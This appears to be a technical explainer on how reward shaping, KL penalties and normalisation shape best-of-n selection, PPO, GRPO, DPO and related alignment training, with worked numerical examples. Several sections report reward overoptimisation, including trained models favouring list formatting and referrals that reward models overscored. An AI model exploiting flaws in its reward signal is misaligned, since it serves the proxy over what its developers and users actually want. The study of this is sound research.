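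Large shifts in the distribution require especially many samples, since KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* estimates that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per answer, and describes 10 nats as roughly the distance that reinforcement learning had typically reached, on tasks such as summarisation, before the true reward began to fall. A small n can still be effective. In the WebGPT project, best-of-64 outperformed the model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because its 64 attempts let it visit many more websites.

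Drawing one output at a time and stopping at a good one saves generations. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* calculates that, when the distribution of rewards is known, the best stopping rule matches the average percentile of best-of-64 with about 33 generations. But the user waits far longer because the generations no longer run in parallel. The size of rewards also matters again if the stopping rule weighs the expected gain in raw reward against a penalty for another draw, since doubling every reward would make the program draw more. The paper removes this dependence by using percentiles in place of rewards. The gaps between rewards also matter in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), whose method picks among the samples at random and favours higher rewards.

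Best-of-n can only return outputs that the starting model generates, whatever the reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a language model normally gives every possible sequence some positive probability, so the limit in practice is how rare an output is relative to the number of draws. A proof in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-n can multiply the probability of any output by at most n. At n = 1,000, an answer that the starting model gives once in a million attempts will appear at most once in a thousand queries, however high its reward. This bound limits how often best-of-n returns rare outputs that the scorer overrates, but it also limits how often it returns rare good answers. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that if good answers are too rare for a given n, there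 are pass/fail rewards on which selection must fall short, even if the scorer makes no mistakes.

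## Updating the model's parameters by gradient

Gradient training moves the model's parameters, written here as one long vector θ, in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The parameters affect an output's probability but not its reward, so the gradient, which collects the derivatives with respect to every parameter, is

∇E[r] = Σ r(x, y) · ∇π(y|x)

No program can add up this sum over all possible outputs. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, recount the step that makes sampling possible, which goes back to Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇ ln π = ∇π/π, so ∇π equals π · ∇ ln π, and the sum becomes an average over the model's own outputs:

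∇E[r] = E[r(x, y) · ∇ ln π(y|x)]

Moving the model's parameters a small step along the vector ∇ ln π(y|x) makes output y more likely. Gradient training samples outputs, multiplies each one's vector by its reward, and moves the parameters a small step along the average.

Subtracting the same number b from every reward for a prompt leaves the gradient unchanged. The subtracted term is b · Σ ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. If b is the expected reward, the subtraction turns the reward into the advantage, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Without the subtraction, rewards near 100 would strongly push up the probability of every sampled output, and the differences between outputs would show only after many samples.

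### The push on each output

The formula is easiest to follow in a model that has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each output. Let z_k be the logit of output k, and let a softmax turn the logits into probabilities:

π(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The derivative of ln π(y) with respect to z_k is 1 − π(k) if y is k, and −π(k) otherwise. Putting this into the policy gradient gives

∂E[r]/∂z_k = π(k) · (r(k) − E[r])

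The push on an output's logit is therefore its probability times its advantage. For the four-output example:

| Output | Probability | Push, original reward | Push after edit 1 | Push after edit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.375 | −1.05 | −0.348 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.075 | −0.33 | 0.092 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.1875 | −0.015 | 0.196 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.1125 | 1.395 | 0.060 |

Under the original reward, D has a higher reward than C but gets a smaller push, because the model produces C three times as often. Edit 1 raises the expected reward from 0.75 to 2.10. B and C are then below average, so their pushes become negative. The gradient becomes four times as long and rotates by about 48 degrees. Edit 2 rotates the gradient by only about 7 degrees, and D still gets a positive push even though it now ranks below C.

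An output's probability can rise at first even when a gradient step lowers its logit. After edit 1, the first small step lowers the logits of B and C, but it lowers A's logit much further, so B and C become slightly more likely. They lose probability to D only later in training.

In a real language model, all outputs share parameters instead of each having its own logit, so a step that favours one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. But the gradient is still a sum over outputs, with each output's direction weighted by π · (r − E[r]).

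### How the changes to a reward affect the gradient

Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt raises their average by the same amount, so the advantages and the gradient don't change. This requires each output's reward to depend only on that output. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that also depend on the other outputs sampled for the prompt, such as a bonus for being different from them. With such rewards, subtracting the group's average changes what training optimises. In groups of two, both outputs receive the same bonus for differing from each other, so the subtraction removes it completely.

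Multiplying all rewards by k multiplies the gradient by k. In plain gradient ascent, this has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, by k. Many developers use the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's typical gradient size. If k applies from the start of training, it multiplies both the gradient and the estimate, so it largely cancels. In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) treat a gradient's direction as more important than its size because training usually normalises gradients. Adam cannot remove a factor that differs between prompts, because prompts with inflated rewards contribute more to the direction of the combined gradient.

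An order-preserving change can have a much larger effect, as edit 1 shows. The average reward lies between the highest and lowest rewards, so the unique best output always has a positive push and the unique worst a negative one, but the push on an output between them can be positive or negative. A change that moves the rewards closer together makes the pushes smaller, which can slow learning.

Edit 1 changes the early steps of training but not its ideal endpoint. Without a KL penalty, the model maximizes expected reward by always giving the top-ranked output, which is D under both the original reward and edit 1. Edit 2 barely alters the first step but moves the ideal endpoint from D to C.

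Like expected reward, the gradient is linear in the reward. If the reward changes by δ, the push on output k changes by π(k) · (δ(k) − E[δ]). An error in the reward for one rare output therefore changes the push on any output by at most as much as it changes the expected reward, although the effect grows if training makes the rare output more common. Zero-mean noise doesn't change the expected gradient, but it makes individual updates less precise. Adding a second reward λ · s adds λ times the gradient of s, so the relative scales of the two rewards affect the gradient too.

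### What a KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, training maximises E[r] − β · KL(π‖p), where p is the starting model. The penalty's gradient is zero at the first step because the KL divergence has its minimum at π = p. It grows as the model moves away from p, and at some point it cancels the gradient of the expected reward.

The balance point has an exact formula. Define the tilted distribution

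π*(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β · ln(π*/p) + β · ln Z. Substituting this for r in the objective, the terms with p cancel:

E[r] − β · KL(π‖p) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the trained model π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. With β = 1, the example gives:

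| Output | Starting model | Original reward | After edit 1 | After edit 2 | Original reward doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.146 | under 0.001 | 0.181 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.238 | under 0.001 | 0.296 | 0.071 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.323 | under 0.001 | 0.402 | 0.264 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.293 | over 0.999 | 0.121 | 0.649 |

A per-prompt constant c added to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(c/β), so it cancels. Rescaling the rewards no longer cancels, because doubling them has the same effect as halving β. The result depends on the rewards only through r/β, so a β chosen for one reward model may be far too weak or too strong for another. Adam does not correct for this, since it rescales the combined gradient of reward and penalty and leaves the balance between them unchanged.

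The optimum also depends exponentially on the gaps between rewards. After edit 1, all outputs other than D together have a probability of about five in a trillion. Edit 2 changes the reward by only 1.1 points and has a moderate effect, since the exponential is continuous. These numbers describe the optimum and not necessarily the trained model, because training may stop well before the optimum or the model may be unable to represent it.

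### PPO

Generating outputs is expensive, so PPO lets a program take several steps on one batch of samples. The samples become slightly outdated as the model changes, so PPO applies the importance weights described earlier, the ratio of new to old probability, written here as ρ. It also limits how much each output can gain from them. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give the quantity that PPO maximises, averaged over samples:

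min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

A is the advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. If ε is 0.2, an output with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely, and one with a negative advantage stops once it has become 20% less likely. Clipping limits how much the model changes only within a single batch, because the next batch starts from the updated model.

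PPO's baseline comes from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), this network is typically about as large as the language model itself, so it adds substantially to the memory and compute needed for training. When applied to language models, PPO also usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token before computing advantages.

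### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which drops the value model and compares outputs to the same prompt with one another. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Sample a group of G outputs for each prompt from the current model.
2. Score every output with the reward function.
3. Compute each output's advantage as (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where both statistics come from the rewards in its group.
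4. Assign that advantage to every token of the output.
5. For each token, compute PPO's clipped term with the token's own probability ratio. Average over the tokens of each output, then over the group.
6. Subtract β times an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model, and update the parameters.

For the estimate in the last step, the program computes q − ln q − 1 at each token, which is never negative. Here q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, set β to 0.04 and took only one step on each batch, so the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when sampled was still 1 and clipping had no effect. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH test.

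The group mean includes the output's own reward, so it is not quite an independent baseline. But subtracting it from rᵢ gives (1 − 1/G) times the difference between rᵢ and the mean reward of the other outputs. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses this to show that Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, matches an older leave-one-out method up to a constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation is the step that changes how training responds to the reward.

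Replacing r with k · r + c, with k above zero, leaves every GRPO advantage the same, and k and c can even differ from prompt to prompt. Other order-preserving changes still have an effect. Suppose that a group of four contains A, B, C and D once each:

| Output | Advantage, original reward | After edit 1 | After edit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.34 | −0.66 | −1.52 |
| B | −0.45 | −0.58 | −0.28 |
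| C | 0.45 | −0.50 | 0.96 |
| D | 1.34 | 1.73 | 0.84 |

Edit 1 makes C's advantage negative, as it did in the plain gradient. But D's advantage rises only from 1.34 to 1.73, because its large reward also increases the standard deviation. No advantage in a group of G outputs can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for a group of four and 7.9 for a group of 64. A single extreme reward therefore has a limited effect on its own output's advantage, but it brings the other outputs' advantages closer together.

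A change to one score therefore affects the whole group. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same grader score fixed groups of responses twice and compared the updates that each set of scores would produce. The differences in the normalised advantages were correlated across each group. Similar differences had different effects at different stages of training, and the two updates sometimes had a negative inner product, so they pointed in partly opposite directions.

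GRPO also applies the KL penalty after the normalisation, so the reward's scale no longer affects the balance between reward and penalty. With very large groups, the reward part of the update is the gradient of r/σ with σ held fixed, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards under the current model. If the program uses the exact gradient of KL(π‖p) and small steps, training settles at a distribution proportional to p · exp(r/(βσ)). With β = 1 in the example, D ends up with a probability of about 0.28 under the original reward and 0.31 after edit 1, compared with 0.293 and almost 1 without the normalisation.

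### Groups of two, and a counterexample

In a group of two, the standard deviation is half the difference between the rewards, so the better output always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference is. If the rewards are equal, there is no update.

Averaged over all possible pairs of outputs, the push on output k is its probability multiplied by the difference between the chance that a fresh output ranks below it and the chance that one ranks above it. For A, B, C and D, this gives −0.25, 0.09, 0.1125 and 0.0475, both before and after edit 1. Edit 2 swaps C and D, which raises the push on C to 0.1275 and lowers the push on D to 0.0325. Each push equals the output's probability under best-of-2 minus its probability under the current model. Before edit 2, for example, the push on D is 0.0975 − 0.05 = 0.0475. In this case gradient training, like selection, depends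 only on how the outputs rank, so order-preserving changes to the reward don't affect it.

In general, the update can then no longer follow the gradient of expected reward. Yang, Du and colleagues prove this with a small counterexample. A model chooses with equal probability among three actions, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 3. The average reward is 4/3, so the true gradient pushes the actions by −4/9, −1/9 and 5/9. With normalisation in groups of two, the expected pushes are −2/9, 0 and 2/9. The middle action's reward is below average, but its pushes cancel because its reward is higher than one of the others and lower than the other.

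The two directions differ by only about 11 degrees in the counterexample, but the difference can be large when rewards are more lopsided. In the four-output example after edit 1, the expected update for groups of two is about 55 degrees away from the gradient of expected reward. This is a defect if D really is worth 30, because most of that value has no effect on training. If 30 is instead a scoring error that preserves the ranking, the normalisation removes the error's effect.

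*SocialRL* (2026) proves, in a setting with several conversational turns, that the direction of the expected GRPO update approaches that of the policy gradient as the group size G grows, with a remaining error proportional to 1/G. A larger group therefore makes GRPO follow the reward's actual values more closely, including any that are wrong. The group may have to be very large for a rare output such as D, because D's reward affects the update only if the group contains D.

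### Right-or-wrong rewards

When the reward has only two possible values, normalising it does not change the direction of the expected update for a prompt. Let q be the model's probability of passing. Yang, Du and colleagues show that the average of ∇ ln π is ∇q/q over passing outputs and −∇q/(1 − q) over failing ones. Both are multiples of ∇q, so any rule that depends only on the pass/fail results in the group and favours passes over failures gives an expected update in the direction that raises q.

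The reward's numerical values have no effect here either. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) codes a pass as +1 and a failure as −1 and finds that a passing output's advantage is √(failures/passes), counted within its group. Rewards of 1 and 0, or 100 and 0, would give the same result. In a group of eight, a single passing output gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of seven passing outputs gets 0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt in that round.

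Davis and Recht derive the function that GRPO maximises under pass/fail rewards. If q is the probability that a sample passes, the expected update for a prompt with large groups is ∇q/√(q(1 − q)), which is the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√q). This function rises strictly with q, so for a single prompt GRPO maximises q, as plain policy gradient does. They find that training on the passing samples alone also maximises an increasing function of q, in this case one close to ln q.

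With several prompts, the choice of reward function affects how much weight each prompt gets. Under the large-group formula, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time counts about five times as much as one it solves half the time. The difference is much smaller in practice. In groups of eight, 92% of the groups for the harder prompt contain no passing output, and the weight ratio is about 1.4. If a model could solve every prompt perfectly, all these functions would have the same optimum, but if it has to trade performance on one prompt against another, the result may depend on the function.

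Researchers disagree about whether this reweighting helps. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function of q to q itself. Ge and colleagues argue that dividing by the standard deviation gives a sensible step size for each prompt, because the gradient of expected reward changes more slowly where the rewards vary little, so a larger step is safe there. Their proofs assume a simplified model, exact gradients and only one correct output per question. In their experiments on GSM8K and MATH, normalising per prompt worked better at 1.5 billion parameters than either no normalisation or one common scale for all prompts. At 7 billion parameters, the differences were not statistically significant, so the practical benefit for larger models remains uncertain.

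### Reshaping a reward on purpose

Since gradient training responds to gaps between rewards, a developer can change its result by reshaping a reward without altering the ranking. Wang and colleagues, whose method for combining two rewards appeared above, also tested this early on with a single reward. They start from the kind of model they want, one that produces outputs in proportion to p(y|x) · P(good)^(1/β), where P(good) is the probability that an output is good. Comparing this with the tilted distribution shows that the reward should be ln P(good). They call an output good if an annotator would prefer it to a reference answer, so this is the same logarithm that they use when combining rewards. With r_ref for the reference answer's reward, the Bradley–Terry model gives

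u = ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))))

Well below the reference, u rises by almost one point for each point of r. Above it, u flattens and approaches zero. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, then with β = 1, training on r multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on u multiplies it by about 1.01. A learned reward model probably cannot distinguish two such answers reliably, so Wang and colleagues consider the factor of 10 mostly a response to noise.

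For helpfulness, the reference is the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards for each prompt. In the four-output example, this is C's reward of 2. With β = 1, the tilted distribution for u gives D a probability of 0.145 under the original reward and 0.188 after edit 1. Without the reshaping, edit 1 raised D's probability from 0.293 to almost 1.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model with PPO, using separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness and many values of β. As in the best-of-n test, the judges were models, not people. The larger reward model from that test and a larger PaLM 2 model, prompted to choose between answers, each compared the trained models with the starting model. Under both judges, training on u gave better results than training on r at every KL divergence measured. At similar divergences, training on u also produced fewer outputs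 with very low rewards and fewer with very high ones. It made the model less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional, both of which the reward models scored too highly.

An additional experiment on helpfulness isolates the reason for the improvement. Subtracting r_ref without applying the curve did not change performance, as expected, because r_ref is constant for each prompt. Applying the curve with a reference value of zero for all prompts gave worse results than training on r. Preference data do not determine the reward's level on each prompt, so a fixed reference may be far too low for one prompt and far too high for another. Per-prompt constants in the reward cancel in the gradient only if the developer does not first put the reward through a curve.

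Later work has reshaped rewards for other purposes. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) tests a penalty that grows exponentially as the reward falls and leaves high rewards nearly unchanged. This strongly discourages the worst outputs, but according to the paper, progress should stall once the model rarely produces them, because training can penalise only the outputs it samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reshapes rewards in the opposite direction, using an order-preserving power function to create extreme rewards and study their effects in GRPO training.

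The effect of such reshaping depends on how the training method normalises rewards. In groups of two, neither the power function nor Wang and colleagues' curve could have changed GRPO's normalised advantages. The 2026 experiments used groups of four, where the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards still affect the advantages, although with standard GRPO normalisation no advantage could exceed √3.

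## The view that the procedures are interchangeable

On the view that the procedures are interchangeable, what matters is the distribution a procedure targets and how strongly it optimizes the proxy reward. A user who receives an answer cannot tell whether a program picked it from 64 samples or a trained model produced it directly. If both systems give every possible answer with the same probability, they differ only in the computation they use. On this view, edit 1 had such different effects in the preceding sections because the procedures had different target distributions, and the contrast should disappear once they share one.

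Even estimation can serve the same objective as gradient training. If a developer estimates E[r] − β · KL(π‖p) for each candidate model and keeps the one with the highest value, the chosen model is the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the tilted distribution, which is the target of KL-penalised training.

### Nearly equal reward implies nearly equal outputs

Yang and colleagues, whose theorem on long outputs appeared at the start, first prove a more general result. For a given limit on KL divergence, only one distribution has the highest expected reward, namely the tilted distribution π* whose β makes its divergence equal to the limit. Any other distribution π satisfies

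KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖p) − KL(π*‖p) + (E*[r] − E[r]) / β

where E*[r] is the expected reward of π*. If π stays within the limit, the first two terms on the right add up to zero or less. A method whose expected reward falls short of the maximum by ε is therefore at most ε/β nats from π*, however it works internally.

The result is useful only if best-of-n does earn nearly the maximum. In the four-output example, best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.57 nats, and the tilted distribution at the same divergence compares with it as follows:

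| Reward used | Expected reward, best-of-4 | Highest possible at 0.57 nats | KL divergence of best-of-4 from that optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |
| After edit 1 | 6.72 | 12.51 | 0.50 |

Under the original reward, the optimum and best-of-4 have similar distributions. After edit 1, the optimum gives D a probability of 0.40, while best-of-4 still gives it 0.19 because the edit did not change the ranking. Whether the procedures agree therefore depends on the shape of the reward.

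### Long outputs and well-behaved rewards

The theorem on long outputs gives conditions under which best-of-n does achieve nearly the maximum reward. It assumes independent tokens and additive rewards, so an output's probability and reward depend only on how often each token appears. For an output of m tokens, the probability of a given mix of tokens falls roughly as exp(−m · k), where k is the KL divergence of that mix from the model's token distribution. A set of n = exp(mδ) samples will therefore almost certainly include the mixes with k below δ and almost never include those with k above δ. Best-of-n returns the sample with the highest reward, and its mix is close to the best possible within a KL divergence of δ nats per token. The tilted distribution produces that same mix.

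As the sequence length m grows, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted distribution goes to zero. The total divergence may still grow, but more slowly than m. Best-of-n also needs an enormous number of samples unless the shift per token is very small. For 1,000 tokens, a shift of 0.01 nats per token takes about 22,000 samples, and a shift of 0.1 nats takes about 10⁴³.

Numerical tests suggest that agreement does not always require long outputs. Yang and colleagues drew starting distributions and rewards at random for a single choice among more than 1,000 outputs. The two distributions were at most 0.01 nats apart for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the distance stayed below 0.5 nats. Randomly drawn rewards probably rarely contain an outlier like the one in edit 1, which would explain part of this agreement.

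*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the theorem to tokens that form a Markov chain, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring tokens. It also settles when the match is exact for a single choice. If u is an output's percentile in the starting model's ranking, the reward must have the form

r = b + β · (n − 1) · ln u

for some constant b. Such a reward has a ceiling at b, and outputs far below the ceiling are exponentially rare. Edit 1 has the opposite shape, with one rare output far above the rest. No finite set of outputs meets the condition exactly, but in an evenly spaced version with d outputs the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/d².

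These assumptions fit some real rewards poorly. For example, a single wrong step can invalidate a proof, so a checker's score for the proof is not a sum of scores for its tokens.

### Overoptimisation by selection and by PPO

Two procedures that aim at the same distribution could still exploit a faulty proxy differently before they reach it. Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this question. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO, and recorded the gold model's score as optimisation progressed.

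In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the following curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: true reward = d · (a − b · d)
- PPO: true reward = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and this b is unrelated to the ceiling above. The true reward of best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With PPO, the true reward returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The PPO formula cannot be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

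PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and also far more to lose it. Best-of-n always samples from the starting model, whereas each PPO step updates the model produced by the previous step. Without a KL penalty, PPO's divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised.

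The curves for best-of-n and PPO are much more alike when true reward is plotted against proxy reward, so a given increase in proxy reward corresponds to a similar change in true reward under either method. This is the best experimental support for interchangeability, but PPO initially needs a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same true reward as best-of-n, and its true reward later reaches a higher peak.

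Two further results suggest that the proxy matters more than the details of the run. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model with one of 6 billion, the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward barely changed. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this second result could depend heavily on the training settings, and they mostly used default settings for PPO.

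### Preference data as a common limit

If the choice of procedure matters little, something else must limit how much true reward a developer can gain. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose two limits, the KL divergence K that the developer allows and the number M of pairwise comparisons used to train the proxy. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and ln M.

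The proof starts from a large stock of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A model that knows nothing about these rewards earns the average. Each of the two quantities then sets its own ceiling:

1. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²). A budget of K nats therefore buys a gain of at most σ · √(2K).
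2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any other answer. The best of 2M normal draws is on average at most σ · √(2 ln(2M)) above the mean.

The full theorem replaces 2M by 1 + 2pM, where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Neither step depends on how the model reached its distribution, so the ceiling applies to best-of-n, gradient training and any other procedure. Aouad and colleagues construct a case in which the optimum of KL-constrained training comes within a constant factor of the ceiling. A procedure that has not reached its optimum can fall well short of the ceiling.

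Their experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 stored answers each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxies, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. On the √(ln M) curve, the peak rises slowly with more data, since √(ln M) increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

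A curve in ln M, without the square root, explained 99.0%. The tests could not distinguish it from √(ln M) for the smallest proxies, but they favoured √(ln M) for the two larger sizes. The curve also described the results well when random noise had changed a third of the preference labels, and when the answers' true rewards were visibly not normally distributed.

Replacing best-of-n with tilting hardly changed the fit, which still explained 99.1% for the smallest proxies. To tilt, Aouad and colleagues gave each stored answer a weight proportional to exp(r/β) and calculated the weighted average of the true rewards. This updates no parameters, so the experiment compares selection with the ideal endpoint of KL-penalised training, not with gradient training itself. They leave tests with trained models to future work. The experiment also tests only how the peak depends on M, not the predicted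 role of K.

### Giving gradient training the aim of selection

If the aim determines how a procedure responds to the reward, gradient training with the aim of best-of-n should be unaffected by order-preserving changes. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to construct such an aim by proving that the best-of-n distribution is the optimum of KL-penalised training for a different reward. When repeats and ties are negligible, this reward is ln u, where u is the percentile, and β = 1/(n − 1). The tilted distribution is then proportional to p · uⁿ⁻¹, as in best-of-n.

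For a small set of outputs, the new reward needs a correction for repeated draws. With n = 4 and the correction included, the example gives:

| Output | Original reward | New reward | New reward after edit 1 | New reward after edit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| B | 1 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| C | 2 | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0.386 |
| D | 3 | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.270 |

The optimum of training on the new reward with β = 1/3 is the best-of-4 distribution. Edit 1 doesn't change any value of the new reward, so it changes neither the optimum nor any gradient step. Edit 2 still affects training, as it does selection.

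The exact percentiles cannot be computed, so Sessa and colleagues estimate them during training by drawing 16 outputs from the starting model and counting how many score no higher than the output in question. They combine a policy gradient on the percentile-based reward with supervised training on the outputs that best-of-n selects.

Errors in the estimated percentiles matter more as n grows. At n = 64, mistaking the 99th percentile for the 100th makes an output's target weight almost twice as large. Sessa and colleagues avoid this problem by training repeatedly with a small n. Taking the best of two samples from a best-of-2 model is equivalent to best-of-4, and six rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-64. In their test on news summaries, repeated training kept improving after single-target runs with n of 4, 8 and 16 had levelled off, and its curve of reward percentile against KL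 divergence was essentially the same as theirs. Sessa and colleagues also conjecture that the percentile-based reward is harder to exploit than a raw reward. However, an output that the scorer wrongly ranks first still has the highest percentile.

The BoNBoN paper by Gui and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion using the win rate against the starting model. It treats best-of-n and KL-penalised training as two ways of reweighting the starting model's outputs by an increasing function of the reward. The weights that give the highest win rate for a given KL divergence are exp(c · u), where u is the output's reward percentile and c is a constant. This is the tilted distribution for a reward equal to u. Best-of-n comes within one percentage point of that optimal win rate at every n, whatever the gaps between rewards. After edit 1, best-of-n is therefore nearly optimal by win rate but far from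 optimal by expected reward.

An objective that involves selection can still depend on the size of rewards. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) train a model for use with best-of-k by maximizing the expected highest reward among k samples. Up to a constant factor, they replace each output's reward with the average of the highest rewards in all groups of k outputs from the pool that include it. For a pool of A, B, C and D and k = 2, the new rewards are 2, 2, 2.33 and 3. After edit 1 they are 11, 11, 11.33 and 30, so C drops from exactly average to well below average. The ranking determines which output has the highest reward in each group, but the gradient also depends on the size of that reward.

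Their experiments do support the claim that the aim matters. Ordinary GRPO training on programming problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 21.1% to 25.7%, but lowered its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts from 54.1% to 51.6%. Training for the best of k samples improved the expected maximum by up to 3.7 percentage points over the baselines.

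### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without fitting a separate reward model. It uses the fact that the tilted distribution determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. The implied reward of an answer y is β · ln(π(y|x)/p(y|x)), and DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula:

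P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [ln(π(y₁|x)/p(y₁|x)) − ln(π(y₂|x)/p(y₂|x))]))

Gradient steps then adjust π until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences. If the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the fit is perfect, the result is the tilted distribution for the underlying reward, which is also the target of KL-penalised training. If the target and the optimisation pressure are what matter, DPO should overoptimise too. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found overoptimisation in direct preference methods, with performance first rising and then falling. Overoptimisation therefore does not require a separate scorer.

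But models with similar win rates can produce very different text. Gui and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on dialogue and summarisation, using another reward model as the judge. When DPO and a related method called IPO matched the win rate of BoNBoN, their answers could be nearly twice as long on average, and the estimated KL divergence did not reflect this change well. Both methods' losses depend on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each training pair. Training can improve this ratio while making both answers less likely, which shifts probability to other answers, often very long ones. Yang and colleagues' result does not rule this out, because it constrains only models that earn nearly the highest reward possible at their KL divergence.

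### Equal targets and unequal paths

Two training methods can have the same optimum and still produce different models. The simplest way to imitate best-of-n is supervised training on the samples it selects. With unlimited data, the optimum of this training is exactly the best-of-n distribution, but in Gui and colleagues' experiments the trained model barely improved on the starting model. BoNBoN adds a second loss that uses the best and worst of each set of samples. That loss also has the best-of-n distribution as an optimum, and training with both losses brought the model much closer to that distribution.

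Bagirov and colleagues ran GRPO with a reward of 1 for programs that pass all tests and 0 for all others. Although the expected value of this reward is the pass rate, the pass rate on new problems fell from 21.1% to 9.2%. It rose to 25.7% in a run that rewarded the share of tests passed. Best-of-n selection with the all-or-nothing reward returns a passing program at least as often as a single draw does, when passing is judged by the tests used for selection.

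In the four-output example, every tilted distribution for the original reward makes D more likely relative to C, and so does best-of-n for every n above 1. But the first steps of gradient training make D less likely relative to C, even when the gradients are exact. A developer who stops there has a model that matches no tilted distribution and no best-of-n distribution.

The optimiser, not the objective, causes this detour. If each step changed an output's logit in proportion to its advantage, without also multiplying by its probability, the model would pass only through tilted distributions. The natural gradient, which measures step size by the change in output probabilities, does this in the example. The optimisers used for language models generally do not follow it exactly.

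Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their PPO runs. Without the penalty, the optimal model always gives the output with the highest proxy reward, but the true reward began to fall long before any run could reach that optimum. Their PPO curve describes models partway to that optimum, where each output's probability depends on how strongly training has pushed it so far.

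## Whether small reward changes can cause large changes in behaviour

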